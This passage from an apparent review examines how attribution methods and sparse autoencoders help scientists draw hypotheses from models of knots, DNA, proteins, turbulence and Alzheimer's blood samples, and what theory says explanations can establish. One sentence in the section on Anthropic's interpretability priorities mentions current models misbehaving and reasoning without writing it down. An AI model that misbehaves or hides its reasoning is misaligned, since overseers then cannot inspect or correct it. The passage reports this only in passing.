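Here K is the knot and Re means the real part. The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle, whose slope would be 0. It is roughly twice the signature. For example, one knot with twelve crossings has a slope of −18.6 and a signature of −8, and the simpler stevedore knot has a slope of 1.8 and a signature of 0. A linear model that used only the slope matched the original network's 78%.

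*Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* (Mengaldo, 2024) distinguishes which data a model relied on, which attributions can reveal, from why those data matter, which people have to work out. In the knot case, working out why the data mattered took most of the effort.

The team first conjectured that the gap between slope and signature could not grow much faster than the volume. In symbols, with σ for the signature, there would be constants c₁ and c₂ such that every hyperbolic knot satisfies

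|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

Several large datasets supported this conjecture. The team then generated about 36,000 knots of a special braided form, chosen to break it, and found counterexamples among them. When three strands of a knot run in the same direction, giving them q full twists lowers the slope by about 9q, but twice the signature falls by only about 8q. The conjecture fails because this gap keeps growing with q while the volume stays below a fixed limit.

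Heavy twisting also creates a very short closed path in the space around the knot. Mathematicians measure this with the injectivity radius, which is small when such a path exists. It had been among the next most important inputs in the gradient analysis, and adding it repaired the conjecture. The theorem states that there is a constant c such that every hyperbolic knot satisfies

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) / inj(K)³

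The proof that Davies, Juhász and colleagues published in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2024) does not use the network. They divide the space around the knot into tetrahedra, numbering at most a constant times vol(K)/inj(K)³. From these they build a surface whose edge is the knot, and apply a 1978 theorem that gives a knot's signature from any such surface. They also prove a version that replaces the injectivity radius with a correction for each short path that links the knot an odd number of times.

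This division of labor from 2021, in which the network helped people choose three quantities to think about, is now outdated. By late 2026, AI systems were themselves finding proofs for famous open problems.

### How much the attributions contributed

*Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022) called the theorem perhaps the most impressive result so far from applying machine learning to knots. But the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who went through the project step by step in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), found that machine learning's only contribution was to show that three of about twelve numbers largely predict the signature. People chose the candidates, defined the slope, found the counterexamples and wrote the proof. Davis argued that conventional statistics would probably have been enough, given so few inputs and millions of examples.

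Davis didn't run that comparison, and the choice of statistical method would have mattered. A plain linear regression on the raw inputs might well have missed the longitude, which affects the size of the slope but not its sign. Other standard methods, including the support vector machine Davis suggests, can handle such a relationship. So the criticism of the neural network is plausible, but any of these methods would still have needed a way to identify the important inputs.

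Davis gave deep learning more credit for the project's other result, in representation theory, the study of linear symmetry. The network's inputs were graphs with up to 362,880 nodes, too large for anyone to develop an intuition about. A gradient analysis showed that edges of one type appeared unusually often in the parts of the graph that influenced the network's predictions. The mathematicians had not expected this, and it led them to a way of splitting each graph in two. They proved that one such split yields the polynomial they wanted to calculate. They conjectured, but did not prove, that every such split does, and checked this on about three million graphs.

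Knots suited this approach for reasons that few scientific datasets share. Each input was already a mathematical concept, so a high score, unlike a bright patch on a heat map, immediately gave the mathematicians something to reason about. The data were also plentiful and nearly free of error. Software can generate new knots without limit and calculate their invariants, and no clinic's lighting or patient's eyeliner can affect the result. (The calculations did sometimes fail, in up to 7.8% of cases for the injectivity radius.)

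The team's first conjectured inequality was false, even though they had plentiful data. It held in all the ordinary datasets and failed only on knots designed to violate it, so more data of the same kind might never have exposed the error.

The proof removed the remaining doubt because it covers every hyperbolic knot, including kinds nobody sampled, and would hold even if the gradients had misrepresented the network. The mathematicians can also explain and defend each step, so the theorem is both verified and understood in Heidari and Mohseni's sense.

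### Weak motifs in DNA

Biologists can't prove a hypothesis in this way, but they can sometimes test it by changing the phenomenon itself. Weilert, Brennan and colleagues did this in *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility* (2026) for a pattern they found in the DNA of mouse embryonic stem cells.

Much of a cell's DNA is wound around protein spools called nucleosomes, which makes it hard for other proteins to reach. Pioneer factors are proteins that open up this DNA by binding to short sequences called motifs. Strong motifs are easy to recognize, but weak ones match the ideal sequence only partly, and a search for partial matches finds mostly sequences that resemble the motif by chance.

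The researchers trained a network to predict how open each position in the DNA is, using only the sequence. They then used DeepSHAP, a fast method for approximating Shapley values, to score how much each DNA letter contributed to the prediction. A second program grouped recurring high-scoring stretches into motifs. The resulting map of working motifs included many weak ones.

A separate experiment had recorded where the proteins bind, and the network had not used those data. The great majority of motifs on the map, including weak ones, showed binding by the right protein. The 5,000 best matches that a conventional search found but the map left out showed almost no binding.

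The scores did not explain how a weak motif could have a strong effect, so Weilert and colleagues ran experiments on the network. They inserted motifs into random DNA to measure the effect of each one alone, and deleted motifs from natural DNA to measure the effect of each one among its neighbors. For one pair of proteins, natural surroundings increased the effect of strong motifs by about 35% and that of weak motifs about threefold.

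Next they took pairs of motifs and compared their joint effect with the sum of their separate effects, as in the comparison of 50 with 10 plus 20 in the Shapley example. The averaged scores don't show this difference. The joint effect was usually larger, especially when the motifs were within 70 letters of each other. This suggested that neighboring pioneer factors help each other remove the same nucleosome.

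Weilert and colleagues tested this in living cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. At one site they disabled a weak motif by changing two letters, and the DNA around it became significantly less open. They also disabled the strong motif beside it, and then both. As the network had predicted, the motifs' combined effect was greater than the sum of their separate effects.

A second site contained two copies of a motif with identical sequences, one close to other motifs and one farther away. Disabling the distant copy reduced openness only slightly, but disabling the close copy reduced it more than threefold. Binding-site strength can't explain the difference, because the sequences were the same.

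These experiments changed the cells' DNA and not just the model's input, so they are much stronger evidence than a heat map. But they covered only two sites, with one edited cell line for each mutation and two repeats of each measurement of openness, and the effects differed somewhat in size from the predictions. The claim that cooperation is common across the genome still depends mainly on the network's predictions. Weilert and colleagues acknowledge that these may be unreliable for sequences with several mutations, which differ from the DNA the network was trained on.

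They found broader support in existing data from cells that gradually lost Oct4, one of the pioneer factors. DNA with clustered motifs closed faster than DNA with an isolated Oct4 motif, as a mathematical model of the cooperation had predicted. This comparison covered many sites, but the researchers did not choose which sites had which motifs, so other differences between the sites could have contributed, even though the researchers tried to account for them.

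Without such checks, a high score is weak evidence about biology. *Multimodal deep learning enhances genomic risk prediction for cardiometabolic diseases* used a similar scoring method to rank genes near DNA variants that contributed to predicted disease risk. The paper notes that the method has no calibrated false-positive rate, so it is unknown how many genes would rank highly by chance. It treats genes without other strong statistical support as candidates that need replication and laboratory tests.

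An intervention can also succeed without establishing why it works. In *Improving turbulence control through explainable deep learning*, Beneitez, Cremades and colleagues (2025) used SHAP to score which regions of a simulated turbulent flow mattered most for predicting its future. They then trained a controller to weaken those regions by blowing and sucking fluid at the wall. Drag fell by 33.7%, compared with 31.9% for a controller trained to reduce drag directly. Two other controllers, each trained to weaken a kind of flow structure that physicists have long studied, reduced drag by 26.9% and 20.9%.

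Beneitez and colleagues conclude that their controller targets the mechanisms that sustain turbulence. But they also describe the scores as reward shaping, a training signal that a controller can learn from more easily than from drag itself. Easier learning could explain at least part of the controller's advantage. An earlier analysis, *Classically studied coherent structures only paint a partial picture of wall-bounded turbulence* (2024), found that the high-scoring regions only partly match the familiar structures. An engineer could therefore use the controller to reduce drag without knowing what those regions have in common.

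## Case reports of discovery from a model's internal features

The knot mathematicians could make sense of their attributions because every input was a concept they already knew. Models that read raw DNA or protein sequences receive only letters. Researchers who use mechanistic decomposition therefore look for patterns in a model's internal activity, the numbers it calculates between input and output, where whatever it has learned about genes or disease appears.

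### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is a unit of a network that outputs one number for each input. The obvious way to interpret one is to look for what the inputs that activate it most have in common, but often they seem to share nothing. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls a famous neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

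The usual explanation is superposition. According to this idea, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept its own direction, a particular combination of neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three concepts. It can assign them three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If concept B is present at strength 2, the two neurons output −1 and 1.73. The first neuron's output rises with A and falls with B or C, and the second responds to both B and C. Neither output alone is enough to identify a concept, but the two together are, as long as the concepts rarely occur at the same time.

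Some researchers now think that this account exaggerates the problem. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, has a working hypothesis that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early examples. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, found that switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a large language model increased its error in predicting text by only 2.9%, and that most neurons had one main role. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons in language models detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the task. These studies concern language and image models. Researchers who study models of proteins and genomes have mostly assumed superposition and tried to undo it.

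### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the concepts' directions from the activity alone. These directions are the model's internal features, and unlike input features, nobody chooses them in advance. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard equations. Let x be the list of numbers that a layer outputs for one input. The encoder converts x into a list of feature strengths, f(x), and the decoder converts the strengths back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

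f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The matrix W_enc produces one number per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength and adds up the results. The b terms are constants that the autoencoder also learns. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

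The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of all the feature strengths, weighted by λ.

In the two-neuron example, a good encoder would compare the activity (−1, 1.73) with each of the three arrows. This gives −1 for A, 2 for B and −1 for C, and ReLU leaves only the 2. The decoder then multiplies B by 2 and gets the original activity back.

The penalty matters because other combinations, such as strengths of 1, 3 and 1, reproduce the same activity. Those strengths add up to 5 instead of 2, so training favors the description that uses B alone. The method therefore assumes that few concepts are present at once. If A and B both occur at strength 1, this encoder outputs only 0.5 for each, and the decoder recovers only half of the activity.

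Some autoencoders keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes one for a protein model. This autoencoder expands the 2,560 numbers for each amino acid into 16,384 features, of which 64 are active.

Autoencoders never reconstruct a model's activity perfectly. Beattie and colleagues trained them on an image model, and their standard version lost about 17% of the variation in the model's activity, even with an average of 379 features active. Someone who studies only the features can't see what the model does with the lost variation. Beattie and colleagues also cite evidence that features may change from one training run to another.

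### Naming features and testing their role

An autoencoder produces thousands of numbered features, and researchers have to work out what each one responds to. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) did this for ESM-2, a protein language model trained to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of a protein's sequence. The paper compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a database that labels parts of proteins with concepts such as "binding site".

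For each feature and concept, they calculated precision, the share of activating amino acids that have the label, and recall, the share of labeled regions in which the feature activates at least once. They combined the two as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and counted a match if F1 exceeded 0.5, both on the proteins used to find the match and on a separate set. This is a generous definition of recall, and it had to be. One feature activates on just two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. Its ordinary recall is 0.011, although it finds every such region in the test set. But the generosity also makes the names loose, since "tyrosine recombinase" describes where the feature activates and not what it detects there.

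Fewer than 20% of the features matched any label. Simon and Zou therefore gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet examples of proteins that activated a feature to different degrees, and asked it to describe the feature. Claude then used the description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate it. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72 over 1,200 features. This test is forward simulation done by a model instead of a person. However, Claude predicted only the peak value for each protein and could read the protein's database entry, so it could do well by recognizing a family of proteins without identifying which amino acids activated the feature.

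Even an accurate name describes only what activates a feature, not how the model uses it. To find which features drive an output, researchers can use gradients, as they do for input features. They multiply each feature's strength by the rate at which the output changes with that strength. If a feature has strength 2 and the output rises by 3 for each unit of strength, its estimated contribution is 6.

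Researchers can check the estimate by switching the feature off. They set its strength to zero, decode the altered features, add back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and run the model's remaining layers. If the output falls by about 6, the estimate was good. But the output may hardly fall at all, for instance because it has leveled off or another feature compensates.

Researchers also use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a model's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Some of the information may have passed through from the input. In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish the DNA of bacteria from that of phages, the viruses that infect them. The probes scored 0.95 with one DNA model's activity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.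 They still scored 0.58 when the model had random weights and so had learned nothing.

An intervention on a feature, such as switching it off or turning it up, can show that the model uses the information the feature represents. Simon and Zou tried this with collagen, a protein in which every third amino acid is glycine. They had found three features in ESM-2 that respond to this repeat. In a short sequence, they hid the amino acid three places after a glycine and turned up the three features at the visible glycine only. The model then gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position. Turning up features that respond to any glycine had no such effect. This is good evidence that ESM-2 uses the three features to continue the repeat, though biochemists already knew about the repeat.

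### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* applied these tools to Pleiades, a model that analyzes DNA from blood samples and belongs to the biology company Prima Mente. At the time, nobody knew what the model based its predictions on.

Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood. The fragments carry methyl groups, chemical marks that help control which genes are active. These marks differ between cell types, so they help identify which tissues the fragments came from. Earlier research linked Alzheimer's disease to changes in these marks. Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on 1.9 trillion DNA letters and methyl marks.

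To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente added a classifier that combines Pleiades's activity for many fragments into one prediction per person. It trained the classifier on samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had an Alzheimer's diagnosis, and the two groups were similar in age and sex.

Goodfire began with probes on the last layer of Pleiades. The probes recovered a DNA fragment's methylation and length accurately, and its position in the genome less well. Methylation and length were therefore both available to the classifier, but the probes could not show whether it used either. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradient attribution to find the features that drove the prediction. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance. All nine were strongly correlated with fragment length, whereas Goodfire had expected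 methylation to dominate.

This evidence about the model has gaps. Goodfire describes no experiment in which it switched off the nine features. A feature that correlates with length could also be responding to something associated with length, such as how the cell died.

Fragment length might plausibly matter because of how DNA is packaged. About 147 DNA letters wrap around the core of a nucleosome, and the linking stretch brings the total to 167, a typical length for fragments in blood. When Goodfire plotted Pleiades's activity in three dimensions, fragments of increasing length traced a U-shaped curve that bent differently around certain lengths, including 167. Goodfire interprets this as a sign that the model represents those lengths with special precision, but it describes 167 as a minimum of the curvature in one place and as a peak in another.

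The more important test compared classifiers built without Pleiades. Goodfire calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measures. It resampled the 81 people 100 times and kept the 11 measures that its selection procedure chose in at least 90 of the samples. It used these in a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the measures into a probability. For comparison, it built similar classifiers from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the fragments came from. It tested all the classifiers on 25 people from another cohort, who differed from the first group mainly in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them.

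| Information given to the classifier | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All of these | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Like the color measurements around the fovea, this result comes from real samples, so it would hold even if the nine features misrepresented Pleiades. But it is based on only 25 people. The interval for fragment length starts just above chance and overlaps nearly half of the interval for methylation, so the data suggest but don't establish that length works better.

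The autoencoder also contributed less than it might appear. Cancer researchers already use fragment length to look for tumors, and Goodfire drew on their work when it chose its measures. The analysis of Pleiades gave Goodfire a reason to try this known kind of measurement on a disease in which, according to Goodfire, nobody had studied fragment length systematically. Goodfire describes this use of interpretability as triage of hypotheses, which seems fair.

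Goodfire warns that the differences in fragment length may reflect the disease or may be an artifact of how the data were collected. For example, if the patients' blood had waited longer in the laboratory than the healthy volunteers' blood, more white blood cells would have broken down in the tubes and released their DNA, changing the mix of fragment lengths. The second cohort partly guards against this, because a difference in sample handling in the first study would help the classifier in the second cohort only if the same difference had occurred there. Goodfire's final classifier also performed at chance (0.51) on people with Parkinson's disease, which makes it less likely that the classifier detects neurodegeneration in general but doesn't rule out an artifact.

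Both companies have a commercial interest in the finding. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Prima Mente is developing Pleiades for diagnosis.

Goodfire wrote in January that validation in larger cohorts was underway. The biotechnology magazine GEN reports that Pleiades is part of the SANDBOX clinical study at 15 sites in the United Kingdom. A good result there would support the model as a whole, but researchers would still have to test fragment length separately to learn whether it explained the result. The link between fragment length and Alzheimer's is still a hypothesis with one encouraging test on 25 people, which is too little to support GEN's statement that Pleiades "demonstrated" that fragmentation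 patterns can serve as a biomarker for the disease.

### Known and new biology in protein models

In protein models, sparse autoencoders have mostly found things that biologists already knew. Simon and Zou used the smallest version of ESM-2, which has six layers and represents each amino acid with 320 numbers per layer. At most 46 of these numbers in any layer matched a Swiss-Prot concept, compared with up to 2,548 of the autoencoder's 10,240 features. A later review, *From conservation scores to language models*, gives 2,309 features instead. The features covered 143 of the 433 concepts tested, compared with 15 for the individual numbers.

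The autoencoder had 32 times as many features as the layer's 320 outputs, so it had many more chances to find a match. But it found no biological concepts in a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights, although Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that such methods can yield plausible explanations even of untrained networks. The comparison also doesn't settle the dispute about neurons, because the 320 numbers are the outputs of a whole layer, whereas Tigges and colleagues studied the units inside it.

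Some of the apparent mistakes were informative. One feature responds to a particular amino acid in a short motif called the Nudix box, but it also activated strongly on a protein for which Swiss-Prot lists no such motif. Simon and Zou found the motif listed for that protein in another database, InterPro, so the feature had revealed a missing label in Swiss-Prot rather than unknown biology.

Another feature responds to certain bacterial enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules, and its position suggests where some of them bind a sugar compound and magnesium. Swiss-Prot labels these sites in one of the enzymes but not in most of the others. Simon and Zou say that the proposed sites need further validation. Thousands of features match no label. Some may correspond to motifs that nobody has described, and others to known structures that Swiss-Prot doesn't label, or to nothing useful.

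*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* later compared features with laboratory measurements of the effects of mutations that change one amino acid. The more positions at which a mutation silenced a feature linked to a known function, the more function the protein lost in experiments. The researchers had not trained the autoencoder on those experiments, so the result suggests that the features reflect real properties of proteins and not just quirks of a database.

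*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* comes closer to discovery. The study looked for model features associated with stability at high temperatures in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. It recovered known causes of stability, such as the chemical bridges that hold a protein together, and also found amino acids whose role nobody had characterized, which are candidates for laboratory tests. Researchers still had to interpret the features by hand, and this interpretation is now the bottleneck. Anyone can already download feature strengths for 6.8 billion proteins from the protein model ESMC.

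### A genome model's feature for viral DNA

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) introduced Evo 2, a model trained on 9 trillion DNA letters from a wide range of organisms. Goodfire helped analyze the model with a sparse autoencoder, and its *Interpreting Evo 2* describes features for known elements of the genome, such as the boundaries between the protein-coding and noncoding parts of a gene. Some of these features also located such boundaries in the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data.

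The best-known feature responds to prophages, stretches of phage DNA that have inserted themselves into a bacterium's genome. It also activated on some regions that contained genes typical of prophages but that an existing detection program had not marked as viral. It responded to CRISPR spacers too, which are short pieces of phage DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections, and it kept responding after the researchers scrambled the spacers' letters. They concluded that Evo 2 had learned to associate spacers with phages and had not merely memorized phage sequences. But the scrambled spacers no longer contained phage DNA, so the feature must respond at least partly to the surrounding DNA, and "prophage" is only an approximate name for it.

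The *LAMBDA* benchmark tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes the feature activated cleanly on the prophages, while in others it was noisy or activated elsewhere. Its average score was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activity and about 0.79 for the best conventional program.

The benchmark turned up some possible new prophages, though not through this feature alone. Lindsey and colleagues examined 305 regions that at least two of the DNA models had flagged but were missing from the reference list. They checked the genes in each region by hand and classified 22 regions as likely phages. Even if all 22 are real, they are new examples of a known phenomenon rather than evidence of a new biological principle.

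Researchers can test a discovery method by checking whether it finds something already known. Beattie and colleagues trained an autoencoder on an image model's activity and ranked its features by how well they separated pairs of butterfly subspecies that look alike. The top features corresponded to wing markings that experts use to tell the subspecies apart, though the autoencoder had received no labels for these markings. The method can therefore find a relevant trait, but the researchers say that finding a previously unknown one remains future work.

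Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, call interpretability's record on scientific models mixed, with better results for models of proteins than for models of single cells. They object that interpretability explains the model, not the world, so it can't recover a mechanism the model never learned. This seems right, but it doesn't rule out using features more modestly, as a source of hypotheses.

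### The difficulty of a complete account

All these cases explain a few features of a model and leave most of its workings unexplained. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break language models completely into understandable parts and describe how the parts interact to produce behavior. On December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult and that the team now favored work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

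Lindsey attributes Anthropic's change partly to difficulty, but also to misbehavior by current models that the team needs to investigate and to the growing share of reasoning that models do without writing it down. The change is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that a complete account is impossible. Cammarata draws nearly the opposite conclusion about the field's prospects, based on a preliminary estimate that about 90% of the neurons in one language model have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Even a complete list of these functions would not explain how the neurons work together.

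Anthropic has had more success with translating internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a piece of activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The description replaces the sparse autoencoder's list of features, so nobody has to name thousands of features first. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward faithful or easily interpreted descriptions, so the researchers used other methods to check what the descriptions suggested.

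A scientist looking for a hypothesis may not need a complete explanation of the model, since nine features were enough to point Goodfire to fragment length. A complete explanation matters more for understanding how Pleiades detects Alzheimer's. The nine features account for most, but not all, of the classifier's performance, and the rest could depend on real signs of the disease or on differences between the laboratories' samples.

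## What theory says an explanation can establish

An explanation can mislead scientists about the model or about the phenomenon it models. Some popular feature attribution methods provably can't answer a common question about the model. According to a recent philosophical argument, even a perfect explanation of a perfect model can't show by itself how the phenomenon works.

### Equal scores, opposite behavior

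Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that if an attribution method satisfies completeness and linearity, a feature's score doesn't reliably show how a small change to that feature would affect the output. A high positive score for the redness of the vessels doesn't guarantee that a slightly redder photograph would get a higher output, and a score of zero doesn't guarantee that redness has no effect. People often make both inferences.

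Completeness means that the scores of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output for the input x and its output for the reference r (or its average output, if there are several references):

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(r)

Linearity applies to models whose features don't interact, meaning the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. It requires each feature to get the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

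SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages each feature's gradient along a straight line from the reference to the input, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature's value.

Suppose four models each score a photograph only by the redness of its vessels, r. The reference has r = 0 and the photograph has r = 4.

| Model | Output up to r = 2 | Output above r = 2 | Output at r = 4 | Attribution | Output at r = 5 |
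|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | r | r | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 3r | 8 − r | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 2r | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | r | 4 − r | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Redness is the only feature, so by completeness its score must equal the output at 4 minus the output at 0. Models A, B and C all get a score of 4. But slightly redder vessels raise the output of A, lower that of B and leave that of C unchanged. Model D gets a score of 0, although its output changes as fast as A's.

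Integrated Gradients gives redness a score of 4 in model B because the slope is 3 on the first half of the path and −1 on the second, for an average of 1, which is multiplied by a distance of 4. The steep rise far from the photograph outweighs the fall close to it. Adding more features wouldn't help, since if each model also had a separate term for glare, linearity would keep the score for redness the same.

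Bilodeau and colleagues proved in general that, for any score and any behavior near the input, some model has both. The proof assumes that the models can represent functions with bends, as neural networks can, and that some of the reference data lie outside the neighborhood of the input.

Now suppose a doctor sees only the score of 4 and has to say whether redder vessels would raise or lower the output. The doctor can't tell A from B and so has to answer the same way for both. If the doctor says "raise" with probability p, the answer is right for A with probability p and right for B with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, exactly as they would if the doctor ignored the score and tossed a coin. In the theorem, the two success rates are called specificity and sensitivity, and the result is

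specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

This worst-case result rules out a guarantee that covers every model a network could represent, but the networks people actually train might behave better. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the result with the effect inferred from the scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every comparison, both on the direction of the effect and on whether the feature mattered. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The image tests changed single pixels, though, and people usually read a heat map by region, so these tests may understate its value.

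### Querying the model directly

The theorem has exceptions. All the common methods describe linear models correctly, since these have no bends. The gradient, which needs no reference, is reliable for small enough changes. The scores also correctly attribute the difference between the photograph and the reference, which in models A, B and C is due entirely to redness. People go wrong when they use the scores to answer a different question.

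To answer a specific question about a model, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again. For example, an engineer who wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a classifier can randomly alter the watermark many times. If the output ever changes by more than a set amount, the engineer can conclude that the watermark has an effect. This test never gives a false positive, and the chance of missing a real effect shrinks with every run, provided there is a known limit to how steeply the output can change.

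In the example, the watermark has ten pixels, the engineer changes them by up to 5%, and a shift of more than 1% in the output counts as an effect. About 20,000 runs then give a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect. For a single pixel, the same formula gives five runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody can check every combination of pixels in a photograph this way.

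Researchers therefore have to know what to ask, and attributions can still suggest candidates. Weilert and colleagues worked like this with DNA, using scores to find motifs and deletions to measure their effects. (The theorem may not apply directly to their scores anyway. The proof covers continuous features and extends to features with more than a few possible values, and DNA has only four letters.)

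### Oh and Jin's argument

With enough queries, researchers could in principle establish everything a model does. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) ask what researchers could then conclude about the phenomenon being modeled.

Oh and Jin treat the two links as a chain that scientists check link by link. A model is reliable if its predictions match the outcomes, which gives people a reason to believe those predictions. Faithfulness concerns only what the model computes. But scientists usually want a justified claim about the phenomenon's structure, by which Oh and Jin mean its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organization. They argue that reliability and faithfulness can't justify such a claim, no matter how high they are, because neither check uses any information about that structure.

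Networks trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays relied partly on a confounder, the markers that show which side of the body is which. Heat maps correctly highlighted these markers, and swapping them between positive and negative images confirmed that the networks used them. The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The heat maps highlighted a marker in the same way as a cloudy lung, and people could tell which one was spurious only because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

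Suppose the confounder holds in every population that researchers can test. For example, sick patients might always lie differently on the X-ray table. A model that detects the disease and a model that detects the posture would then make the same predictions for every available patient, so no amount of validation data could distinguish them. Researchers would need an image of a sick patient lying like a healthy one. They would have to create it by editing an existing image or find a ward that positions everybody alike, and either would require prior knowledge of the disease or the patients.

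Finally, Oh and Jin point out that even if a model agreed with the phenomenon on every input, a second model could produce exactly the same outputs by a different mechanism.

### Two mechanisms for a falling ball

For example, take the distance a ball falls in the first tenth of a second as one unit. Without air resistance, it falls 3 units in the next tenth, then 5, then 7, and the total after n tenths is n². One program calculates this total by adding up the values of a number that starts at 1 and grows by 2 at each step. Another multiplies n by itself. For n = 4, the first calculates 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 and the second 4 × 4, and both get 16. They agree for every n, so they are equally reliable.

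The running number in the first program corresponds to the ball's average speed during each tenth of a second, while nothing in the second program corresponds to speed. A feature attribution can't distinguish the programs, because n is the only input and gets the whole score. Mechanistic decomposition could distinguish them, and might describe both perfectly. But suppose two scientists each have one of the programs and a perfect explanation of it. The first concludes that a falling ball has a steadily growing speed, and the second that falling involves no such quantity. Both have the same grounds, a perfectly reliable model and a perfectly faithful explanation, yet only the first is right. Oh and Jin would say that the first scientist was lucky to have that program, and that a belief that is true by luck isn't knowledge.

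An experiment would distinguish the two programs. If we catch the ball after two tenths of a second and drop it again from rest, it falls 1 unit in the next tenth instead of 5. We can reproduce this in the first program by resetting the running number to 1, but the second program has nothing to reset.

The experiment also shows a weakness in the argument. The programs agree "on every input" only because time is the only input. If the data had also recorded when someone caught the ball, the squaring program would have made wrong predictions and failed an ordinary test of reliability. A model that predicts the results of many interventions must get much of the phenomenon's counterfactual organization right, and Oh and Jin count that as structure. They could reply that choosing the interventions takes knowledge from outside the chain, and that several mechanisms might still fit all the results.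 Both replies seem fair, but they leave the argument strongest for models tested only on observations, as in the studies of eye photographs and blood samples.

Oh and Jin consider one way around their argument, which is to allow only models whose parts are connected in the same way as the parts of the phenomenon. A faithful explanation of such a model would describe real structure, but researchers would have put that structure there when they chose the model. They would still not know whether each part works the way its real counterpart does.

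### How-possibly and how-actually explanations

Oh and Jin's conclusion depends on whether a scientist wants a how-possibly explanation, which describes a mechanism that could produce the phenomenon, or a how-actually explanation, which describes the mechanism that does produce it.

Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* uses Thomas Schelling's model of segregation to illustrate the difference between showing how something could happen and showing that it did. Two kinds of coins sit on a checkerboard. Whenever more than 70% of a coin's neighbors are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest free square. Repeating this rule produces a segregated board, even though a coin stays put if just 30% of its neighbors are of its own kind. The model shows that mild preferences could segregate a city without any institutional racism, but not that they have ever done so. Researchers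 only began to test this in real cities many years later, and they found limited evidence for it.

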